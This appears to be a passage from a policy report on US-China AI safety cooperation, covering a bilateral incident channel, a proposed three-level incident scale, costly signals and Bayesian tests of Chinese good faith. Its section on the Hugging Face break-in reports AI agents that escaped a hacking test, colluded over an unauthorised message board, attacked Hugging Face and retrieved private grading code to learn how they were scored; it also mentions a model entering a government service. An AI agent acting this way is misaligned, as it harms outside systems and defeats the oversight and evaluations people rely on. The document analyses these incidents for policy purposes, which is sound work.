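Western governments would be asking China for something many of their own companies do not do. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute judged that none of eight leading companies, Western or Chinese, met emerging safety standards. It also thought binding rules gave the Chinese companies a stronger baseline of accountability on some points. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Mistral came last although the European Union has some of the world's strictest AI rules, so the gap between regulation and conduct that Colville sees in China exists in Europe too.

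Even the best-graded companies fall short in places. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A minimum standard that covered only whether companies run hacking tests would have missed this failure, because the test itself caused the damage.

Competition weakens safety standards in both countries. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Thorbecke thinks American laboratories often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, but that the strongest pressure comes from one another. Chinese developers face similar pressure at home. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro came out within about three and a half months, and each company wanted the best open model. A safety exchange between the two governments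 would do little to reduce competition among companies in the same city.

Moonshot gave up part of K3.1 Pro's hacking skill but kept the general coding ability that most customers pay for, which suggests that the race leaves developers some room for restraint. A developer loses little business this way when the dangerous skill can be separated from the profitable ones. Z.ai would lose more by doing the same, because it sells GLM-5.3 partly as a tool for finding security flaws.

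Demand for testing can also come from abroad. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risk", a phrase that also appears in the title of the DeepSeek report. Concordia was among 20 organisations that the European AI Office chose for a workshop on what qualifications outside evaluators should have. DeepSeek has not explained why it commissioned the assessment, but if it did so partly to reach European customers, a Western law led a Chinese developer to pay for testing without any exchange of methods.

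## Would shared assessment produce timely warnings?

Shared methods might help one government warn the other of a danger in time, even if they never changed a Chinese release. The warning would go through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. The two sides need some common measure because a warning is of little use unless the receiver can tell how bad the danger is.

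### What is public about the channel

In September Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Stanciuc adds that he presented it as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. Within a week both governments had announced a channel, which was for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese text. In his November speech Bessent described it as a direct line for "serious" incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

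These descriptions cover different events. A chatbot that gives deadly medical advice is arguably a serious AI incident, but it does not threaten national security. EconoTimes paraphrases Bessent as saying each government would report incidents involving its own models. On that reading, American testers who found a danger in a Chinese model would have no duty to tell Beijing.

Neither government has published who will staff the channel, which events should be reported or what the receiver should do after an alert. The trade officials who lead the talks would need a tester on hand to explain a report of AI agents loose on a network. According to Wu, the September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. An AI-driven attack on a port could be reported through either channel, and officials have not explained how they would choose between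 them.

Companies will usually know about an incident before their governments do. American officials reportedly wanted laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Domestic reporting deadlines also differ. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a major cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. If the US government learned of an accident two weeks late, the Chinese government would learn of it even later.

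Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok he thought the channel needed named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents. He thought it could work without strategic trust, because the two sides would only have to admit that they share some vulnerabilities.

### A three-level scale

Of the steps in issuing a warning, classifying the incident is the one that depends on assessment. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning, so one might misread a technical failure as an attack. Agreeing on a word such as "serious" would not fix this. After the May summit both governments claimed to have achieved stability, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*,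 compared their statements and found that the two governments meant different things by the word.

The table sketches what a usable scale might look like. It is an illustration, and neither government has proposed it.

| Level | Something has gone wrong | A test has found a new ability | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model broke its limits, but only the developer's own systems felt the effects | A model passes an agreed test of dangerous ability, but outsiders cannot use it | Summary at the next regular meeting |
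| 2 | The effects reached somebody else's systems, and the developer has stopped them | Outsiders can use such a model, or will be able to within weeks | Written message within 48 hours |
| 3 | Nobody has stopped it, or the other government could mistake it for an attack | People are already using the ability to cause serious harm | Call at once, then a written message |

Officials can fill in the second column with ordinary facts, such as whose computers the agents reached and whether they are still running. The third column needs a test that both sides accept. Washington could not use its own benchmark for dangerous hacking ability because it is classified, but the simulated company network in the British and American tests might work. Suppose a model passed if it completed the whole attack at least once in ten attempts. Kimi K3, which completed it exactly once, would have been at level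 2 because Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days. The strongest American models would pass too, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept a rule that left them out.

Two honest institutes could still disagree by chance. If a model's true success rate is 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If each institute runs its own ten attempts and counts one success as a pass, they will disagree about 45 per cent of the time. With thirty attempts each, that falls to about 8 per cent. At AISI's price for an earlier Chinese model, thirty runs would cost about $1,400. The institutes would still disagree about half the time on a model with a 2 per cent success rate, but such a model is less dangerous. The two sides could also agree that a pass in either country's test triggers a notice.

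### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented incident that might have warranted such a warning is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, two months before the channel existed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July and retrieved private grading code.

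The message board and the commands on OpenAI's computers belong at level 1, because the effects stayed inside the company. The break-in at Hugging Face was at least level 2, and would count as level 3 until OpenAI could say it had stopped the agents.

Beijing had its own reasons to care, because Chinese companies distribute their models through Hugging Face and Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights that month. Anyone who controlled the site's systems might be able to alter the files users download. METR's account of the agents' motive makes sabotage unlikely, but a Chinese official who saw only an intrusion from American computers would not have known it.

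Washington could not have sent a useful warning until OpenAI had recognised the attackers as its own agents and told the government. In its first message, Washington then needed to say only that an American company's test had gone wrong and reached Hugging Face, that no government had ordered it, whether the company had regained control, and that Chinese developers should check their files. The number of agents and their motive could wait for a second message, after the investigation. Washington should have withheld how the agents got out until OpenAI had fixed the flaw they had used.

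The first message would have given away very little capability. It would have embarrassed OpenAI and given Chinese state media a story about reckless American laboratories, but METR's report was public in August, so silence protected the company for only a few weeks. Legal exposure is a bigger deterrent. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had built AI without adequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public...*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A company's lawyers would worry that an early admission to Washington might be used as evidence in such a case.

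The warning might also have made Chinese tests safer, because Z.ai ran its own model on ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking. Z.ai blocked most internet access, but a company that hadn't would have badly needed to know what happened in July.

### Who gains from silence

Accidents like the Hugging Face case embarrass whoever caused them, so governments and companies will hide them if they can. An escape that stays inside a company's own network is fairly easy to hide, but one that reaches another country is not, because the victim may trace it and assume something worse than an accident. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has also disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June. The company found no evidence that the model had opened patient records. If the service had been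 Chinese, Washington would have had a strong reason to explain the incident quickly.

A government takes less blame when it warns about misuse by third parties. If a criminal gang uses an American model against Chinese hospitals, Washington loses little by telling Beijing, and it may want a similar warning when a gang uses a Chinese model against American hospitals. But the evidence often comes from intelligence work or a company's private records, and some hackers have ties to a state. Bessent told CNBC in November that hackers were using Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. There is no public sign that he sent the details to Beijing.

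Developers have the strongest reason to stay silent about a newly found capability. Suppose an American laboratory discovers that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, and nobody outside has noticed. Silence carries no immediate risk. A warning would show Beijing how far ahead the laboratory is and what to aim for, and might push Chinese developers to hurry. A Chinese laboratory would have the same reasons to keep quiet. Shared assessment methods would therefore help most with the warnings that governments are least willing to send. Governments have better reasons to send accident reports, but those need hardly any shared testing.

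Open-weight models are an exception, and the clearest case in which sharing methods would make a warning timely. British and American testers published their results on Kimi K3 about four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, and a Chinese regulator could have used those days to ask the company to wait. The results did not justify such a request, but a later model's might. For a biological danger, a private message through the channel would be better than a public report, which malicious users could also read. But the regulator would have to trust a foreign test enough to act within days, which would be much more likely if its own testers already knew the method and could repeat it.

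### Unanswered calls

Lim and Kok note that the direct lines between Washington and Beijing have been unreliable. On 7 May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists, in what the United States called an accident. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, but Jiang did not take a call until 14 May, although the two presidents had had a direct line since 1998. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone who could speak for Beijing. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

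Chinese leaders seem to have refused contact partly as a protest and partly because they had not yet decided what to say. The equipment was not to blame. An AI accident could easily produce the same situation, with the country at fault anxious to explain and the injured country unwilling to listen. A written notice that needs no reply would still reach the injured country.

The United States and the Soviet Union built a system of that kind. Their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. Staff were on duty around the clock and sent each other notices in fixed formats, at first mainly about missile launches. Under the New START treaty alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices. When Russia suspended its part in that treaty in February 2023, it promised to keep reporting missile launches under an older agreement.

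The centres worked well because both governments had defined the events in advance and the messages were routine. The other side's satellites would detect a launch anyway, so hiding one gained little and could cause a dangerous alarm. China has acted on the same logic at least once, in September 2024, when it told the United States beforehand that it would fire a long-range missile into the Pacific.

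Cyber incidents fit the system less well. Washington and Moscow added them to the centres' work in 2013, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Moscow received the message but kept denying that it had interfered, and more messages could not settle the matter. AI incidents will often lead to similar disputes, because it is harder to tell who ordered an intrusion than where a missile was launched from.

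### What outbreaks suggest

Disease reporting is a closer parallel for dangers that one country can hide for a while. The first known patients with SARS, which killed about 770 people, fell ill in Guangdong in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until 11 February 2003. Officials in Beijing then understated the number of cases until a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, exposed the undercount in April.

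Governments responded by rewriting the International Health Regulations, which since 2007 have given a country 48 hours to assess an unusual event and another 24 to report it if it qualifies. An event qualifies if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Officials can apply these criteria without a common laboratory test, so Washington and Beijing could use something similar for AI accidents before they agree on any assessment method.

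The new rules only partly worked when COVID-19 appeared. The World Health Organization learned of the Wuhan cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice posted online by the city's health commission, within about a month of the first known illnesses. That was much faster than in 2003. But Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence more than a week before it was made public, and officials did not publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January.

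In both outbreaks, local officials who feared punishment withheld information from their superiors as well as from foreigners. AI companies in both countries are in a similar position, and a government cannot pass on what a company has not told it. Fast domestic reporting, with some protection for companies that report early, would help the channel as much as any agreement between the two governments. Doctors, journalists and foreign laboratories also helped bring out the facts about the outbreaks, and independent evaluators and people who test downloaded models could do the same for AI.

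### Warnings that expose or mislead

If Washington told Beijing that a model had found a flaw in widely used software, Chinese defenders could fix it, but Chinese hackers could also exploit it. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that these reports also reach the Ministry of State Security. Chinese officials know that American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. The safest course is to describe the harm first and withhold details of the flaw until software makers have a fix.

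Governments could also lie, for example by reporting their own AI-driven attack as an accident or by exaggerating a danger to get a rival to slow down.

How much such lies would damage the channel depends on how often each side tells them. Suppose Chinese officials start out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that an intrusion from American computers is deliberate. Suppose also that Washington reports 80 per cent of its real accidents and passes off 40 per cent of its deliberate attacks as accidents. If a notice arrives, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to

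(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 11 per cent.

If no notice arrives, the chance of an attack rises to about 43 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a channel can still be informative when some of its notices are lies, and that a missing notice is suspicious once notices are routine. If Washington disguised every attack as an accident, a notice would leave the chance at about 24 per cent, slightly worse than before. Chinese officials would therefore be sensible to treat a notice as evidence and keep their defences up.

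Exaggerated warnings are easier to deal with if the receiver can test the model in question. Beijing could check a claim about Kimi K3 in days, but it could not check one about an unreleased American model and might reasonably suspect a trick to make Chinese developers pause.

### Which warnings need no trust

Warnings about accidents with effects abroad are the best place to start, because the affected country may find out anyway and the sender wants to avoid being blamed for an attack. Warnings about criminals and terrorists come next, as long as the suspects have no ties to either state. Both kinds could begin with a few yes-or-no questions, a written form and staff on duty at all hours. Monthly practice messages would show whether anyone reads them.

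Shared test methods would add most to warnings about open-weight models. Such warnings are plausible in the days between a model's launch and the release of its weights. Neither government is likely to volunteer what its unreleased models can do. A common scale would let a government describe the danger of an unreleased model accurately if it chose to, for example because the model had been stolen, but would not give it a reason to do so.

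## What evidence of Chinese good faith would change minds?

Few people on either side of this debate say what Chinese conduct would change their minds. De la Bruyère and Picarsic want China to earn cooperation but do not explain how, and most supporters of engagement design talks that need no trust. Such talks can cover general testing practice, but Western officials who want to rely on a Chinese score for a closed model, or on a warning about a model that nobody else can examine, have to judge whether Beijing keeps its word when breaking it would be easier.

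### Good faith, goodwill and self-interest

Good faith here means keeping promises about testing even when doing so is burdensome and no outsider would notice a lapse. For example, a laboratory that has promised to retest every model after further training acts in good faith if it does so the week before a launch, when skipping the test would save time.

Good faith is different from goodwill. Russian officers kept sending Washington accurate notices of missile launches through years of hostility, and the notices were still useful. Good faith is also different from self-interest, because a government that tests models out of fear for its own survival would do so without any promise. Sheehan bases "safety in parallel" on self-interest, which may well be enough for an exchange of general practices. Self-interest gives less protection where the two countries' interests differ, for instance over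 a model that helps Chinese hackers or mainly endangers foreigners.

Beijing has promised almost nothing on testing so far, and Xiao concedes that it has not published a clear agenda for the talks. Doubters therefore cannot yet judge whether China keeps its word on testing, and they should first ask for a promise specific enough to check. For example, a developer might promise to publish its scores on a named hacking test within 30 days of releasing any open-weight model, along with the test date and the version tested.

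### Signals that cost something

Private assurances do little to convince a distrustful rival, because an insincere government can give them as easily as a sincere one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by ensuring that they will face consequences later if they break their word, usually anger from the public that heard it. Or they can sink costs by spending money upfront, for example to mobilise troops. In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that real governments do not always behave as the model predicts.

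Later work added two more kinds of costly signal. A state pays installment costs over time whatever it does, while it pays reducible costs up front but can recover some of them through its later conduct. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied all four kinds to AI in 2023. Its examples were public commitments to test models (tying hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), lasting verification and chip accounting in data centres (installment costs), and models that are easier to interpret (reducible costs).

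Expensive acts do not always demonstrate good faith. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It finds that sunk costs work badly because an aggressive state has even more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one, so it would spend the same money, wait, and then strike. That problem is more extreme than a dispute over test scores, but the same reasoning applies. A new testing centre in Shanghai would cost the same whether or not its owners were honest, and a government hoping to obtain American elicitation methods might consider it worth the money.

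A signal is convincing if it costs a dishonest party more than an honest one. Outside testing before release has this property. Suppose that being trusted is worth $100 million to a laboratory, that the tests delay its launch at a cost of $20 million, and that a laboratory caught lying would lose a further $200 million. An honest laboratory gains $80 million by taking the tests. A dishonest one expects to pay 20 + 200*p* million, where *p* is the chance that the testers catch it, so it avoids the tests if *p* is above 40 per cent. The tests can therefore deter dishonest laboratories even if the testers sometimes miss a lie. But if being trusted were worth $300 million, a dishonest laboratory would take the tests even if it were certain to be caught. Signals that work now may therefore fail later, when AI is worth more.

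Beijing probably has a harder time than Washington tying its hands with public promises. Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, and censors can limit criticism of a broken promise. The audiences that could punish Beijing for breaking one are mostly foreign, such as governments that have joined WAICO and companies that buy Chinese models.

### How far one act should move a doubter

Suppose a Western official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China would keep a testing promise in good faith. The odds are then 1 to 4. When China does something relevant, the official should update them by this rule:

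new odds = old odds × (chance of the act under good faith ÷ chance of the act under bad faith).

If the act is twice as likely under good faith as under bad faith, the odds become 2 to 4 and the official's belief rises to 33 per cent. If it is ten times as likely, the odds become 10 to 4 and belief rises to about 71 per cent. An act that is equally likely either way should not change the official's belief, however welcome it is.

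The starting estimate also matters. An official who began at 5 per cent would reach only 34 per cent after the stronger act, so two people can watch the same conduct, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to share a method.

The rule also applies when Beijing doesn't act, provided it had an occasion to. Suppose a good-faith government would hold back a dangerous model half the time and a bad-faith one only one time in twenty. If Beijing allows the release of such a model, the official's estimate of the probability of good faith should fall from 20 per cent to about 12. If no Chinese model has been dangerous enough to hold back, the fact that Beijing hasn't held one back isn't evidence either way.

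### Possible acts, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks seven acts by this standard. The ratios are rough guesses at the order of magnitude, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Act | Has it happened? | Times likelier under good faith | 20 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches about AI safety | Yes, often | 1.05 | 21 per cent |
| Published frameworks | Yes | 1.2 | 23 per cent |
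| Technical experts sent to official talks | Not that either government has announced | 1.5 | 27 per cent |
| Full test reports with unfavourable results | In part, by one company | 3 | 43 per cent |
| Reporting an accident at home before outsiders find it | No public case | 4 | 50 per cent |
| Outside testing before release | In part | 6 | 60 per cent |
| Withholding a profitable model | Only briefly | 10 | 71 per cent |

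Speeches are nearly worthless as evidence of good faith because they are easy to fake. According to Xiao, Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July speech in Shanghai to AI safety. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off". Remarks like these show only that Chinese leaders have noticed the danger. They may be more useful inside China, where an official who wants stricter testing can quote them.

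Frameworks take more work to produce. The Chinese ones show real knowledge of frontier risks, which rebuts the objection that Chinese institutions do not understand what they would be testing for. But a developer can publish a framework and ignore it. A framework becomes better evidence of good faith if it names a threshold and the developer later announces that a model has crossed it.

If Beijing sent people who run AI tests to the official talks, it would help answer the charge that it wants only chips. So far diplomats and trade officials have led the Chinese side. Testers would have to answer detailed questions, and evasive answers would be noticeable. Their presence would still be weak evidence of good faith, because a government acting in bad faith would also want its best engineers in the room to learn what the Americans know.

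The next act is for a developer to publish a complete test report that embarrasses it, which would help address the complaint that nobody can believe Chinese scores. DeepSeek came close with the assessment it commissioned from Concordia AI, but the report appeared long after the model did, and DeepSeek chose the assessor. A developer could also appear candid by publishing a mildly bad result and hiding a worse one. The report would be stronger evidence of good faith if the developer listed every test in advance and then published all the results.

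An early report of an accident inside China would counter the fear that officials there hide bad news, which the SARS outbreak did much to create. It would be strong evidence of good faith if outsiders would probably never have found the accident themselves. A report made after a foreign victim had traced the intrusion would be much weaker evidence. A dishonest government could also report several trivial accidents to make its silence about a serious one look normal. Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel only in September, so the lack of a public case so far is weak evidence of bad faith.

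Outside testing before release bears most directly on verification, because testers would see the model before the developer had committed to releasing it. Security partners got early access to GLM-5.3 to repair software, not to advise on the release, and the British and American tests of Kimi K3 came after its launch. A developer could still cheat by giving testers a weaker version, but for an open-weight model, comparing fingerprints of the tested and released files would expose this.

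Withholding a profitable model ranks first because it has a real cost that the developer cannot easily recover. It would also be the best evidence against the claim that Beijing and its companies see AI purely as a race. Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's decision to trim K3.1 Pro's hacking skill are small steps in this direction, but both companies still released strong models. Outsiders cannot see a model that stays in the laboratory, so a company might announce that it was withholding a model that had turned out badly, or keep a good one for the armed forces. A test report from an outside body would make the announcement far more credible.

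Speeches, frameworks and expert delegations are the three weakest acts. Their ratios multiply to about 1.9, so together they would move the official about as far as a single act twice as likely under good faith as without it. Even this overstates their weight, since one decision in Beijing could produce all three. Chinese companies performed most of the other listed acts that have happened, and a company's caution is only indirect evidence about whether the state would keep a promise.

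All seven acts are visible, but good faith concerns conduct that nobody sees. Surprise checks could reveal some of that conduct. A laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of every internal test report on the day it was written, and a year later outsiders could choose five reports to inspect. If the laboratory had falsified a fifth of its reports, and the outsiders could recognise a false one, they would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one.

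### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

Beijing has already made one promise that required sacrifice to keep and was hard for outsiders to monitor. On 25 September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for economic advantage. Nine months later the security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them at American organisations.

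According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), the number of intrusions FireEye recorded fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

But the fall in intrusions began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested several causes. Xi was bringing military hacking under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Researchers had publicly exposed Chinese hacking units. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers, and in April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on hackers. Intrusions dropped further just before Xi visited Washington, and FireEye thought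 Chinese officials might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, some in the Obama administration saw the decline as proof that their approach had worked. They may have been right, but that would show that China responds to pressure, not that it keeps unenforced promises.

The calculation above shows how much a doubter should have changed their mind in June 2016. A continued fall was very likely if China meant to keep its word, say 90 per cent, but it might well have happened even if China did not, say 60 per cent, because the decline was already under way. The ratio of these chances is 1.5, which raises a 20 per cent belief in China's good faith to 27 per cent. An observer who did not know about the earlier decline might have put the second chance at 30 per cent and raised their belief to 43 per cent.

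The break-ins also continued. FireEye saw 13 groups enter corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Lawfare, a national security law website, noted that the victims included semiconductor firms and American high-tech companies. At one of these companies, the intruders gathered files on navigational software. FireEye admitted that such data could serve military or commercial ends, and the agreement covered only commercial theft. FireEye also relied heavily on evidence from its own customers, and at least one group had switched to tools that were harder to detect after researchers exposed its old ones, so some of the apparent fall in break-ins may have been better concealment.

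Later evidence was worse for Beijing. In November 2017 the US Justice Department charged three Chinese employees of a Guangzhou security firm with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble in a campaign that ran until May 2017. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of directing it. In December 2018 they charged two more men, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal data from more than 45 technology companies. American officials said that this broke the 2015 agreement, and Britain made a similar complaint about its own agreement with China. Beijing denied the allegations. Yet a month earlier Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, had said that Chinese hacking was still well below its level before the agreement, even though China was violating the terms.

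If the later charges were five times as likely under bad faith as under good faith, they would lower the doubter's estimate of good faith from 27 per cent to 7, well below where it started. The agreement may still have been worth signing, since it gave American officials a standard to cite and may have helped keep the number of attacks down. Supporters of AI talks can fairly point to those benefits, but they cannot cite the agreement as proof of good faith.

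A testing promise could be easier to judge than the 2015 cyber agreement, which depended on what a government "knowingly" supported and why. Outsiders could hardly establish either. If China promised to run a named test on a named version of an open-weight model, anyone could check the result by repeating the test. Western officials would also need to watch for years, since the case against China under the 2015 agreement looked weakest in the first nine months.

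### Signs of bad faith, and when to stop

Some conduct that Western officials dislike is not bad faith. A Chinese negotiator who openly asks for chips or refuses to discuss a military model is not breaking a promise. If the distillation accusations are true, some companies will deceive American firms for profit, which is a good reason to doubt those companies' reports but does not show that Beijing has broken its word on testing.

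It would be bad faith to report a score known to be false, to give testers a different model from the one customers receive, to deny through the incident channel an accident that officials knew had spread abroad, or to use a safeguard gap disclosed in confidence to attack someone. A government that punished its own testers for publishing poor results would also lose much of its credibility. A single wrong number would call only for a repeat test. But if a false report were proved, and were ten times as likely under bad faith as under good faith, an official whose confidence in Chinese good faith had risen to 71 per cent would fall back to 20.

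Supporters should have stopping rules too, beyond Sheehan's refusal to trade safety for chips. One would be to stop sharing methods if material from the exchange turned up in an attack, whoever carried it out, until both sides knew how it had got there. Supporters should also lose confidence if no one who runs tests attended a year of meetings. Their case would suffer most if Chinese developers adopted better methods, learned that a model was dangerous and released it unchanged. If the argument from self-interest is right, developers should act on such a result, so repeated releases of this kind would undermine it even if the developers reported every score honestly.

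None of this would require closing the incident channel, which both sides need most when relations are bad.

Opponents of engagement would need to say which Chinese actions would change their minds. Some could reasonably answer that none would, because they object to losing the American lead or to recognizing Chinese laboratories, and Chinese good faith would prevent neither. An opponent whose main concern is broken promises should be able to name a test that China could pass.

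### How Beijing judges Washington

Chinese experts also question American good faith. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks, describes a common Chinese view that Washington seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure and restrictions when it is large. On this view, safety rules are a way to slow a rival. Some Chinese experts also ask why a country without a national AI law should lead the discussion on safety. Their American counterparts reply that state laws and existing consumer protection rules already apply.

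Recent events give this view some support. A few months after the Geneva meeting, the United States hosted AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. The Commerce Department has put Chinese AI organisations on its Entity List, and it announced the latest chip restrictions three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said there that the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Meanwhile, AsiaOne reported that Bessent told CNBC the competition would not affect the understanding on human control of military AI.

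By the narrow definition, the chip controls are poor evidence of American bad faith. Washington would probably have tightened them whether or not it meant to keep a promise on testing, and many Americans who want safety talks also want the controls. The controls are good evidence that Washington lacks goodwill, but Beijing already knew that. The entity listings are harder to dismiss. If CAISI tested models with a Chinese institute and American officials then used what they had learned to sanction it, Beijing could reasonably call that bad faith. Washington's use of its AI lead to set rules would also become bad faith if it agreed to a common danger threshold and then applied it only to Chinese releases.

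Geopolitechs reports that Chinese experts fear evaluations and red-team exercises could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies, a worry that American opponents of joint testing would recognise. It also reports that many in China would see deep inspection of a model's weights and code as crossing a red line. Suspicion already affects the use of American products. Xiao writes that Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model.

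American promises may also not last. Many Chinese observers expect that Congress or a later president could undo an agreement, and some fear that Washington would then cite China's own disclosures as proof that it had not complied. The Geneva channel did lapse when the administration changed. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem, since a signal about one leader's intentions reveals little about the next leader's. They also describe a "power shift" problem, in which a promise made between near-equals binds less once one side is far ahead. Regular meetings help a little with the first problem because each new team has to repeat its assurances. A law establishing the incident channel would help more because a new president could not drop it quietly.

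Washington could also do most of what it wants Beijing to do. CAISI could publish full results for American models, including unfavourable ones, beside those for Chinese models, and release enough retired test items for Chinese testers to repeat its work. The next time an American company's agents escape from a test, Washington could tell Beijing before the press finds out.

American companies have already gone further than Chinese ones on the strongest act in the table. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected partners because most of the flaws it had found in other people's software were still unpatched. Many Americans saw this as caution. A Chinese observer who believes that Washington tries to keep strategic technology to itself could see it as a monopoly, and would then have little reason to think American good faith more likely.
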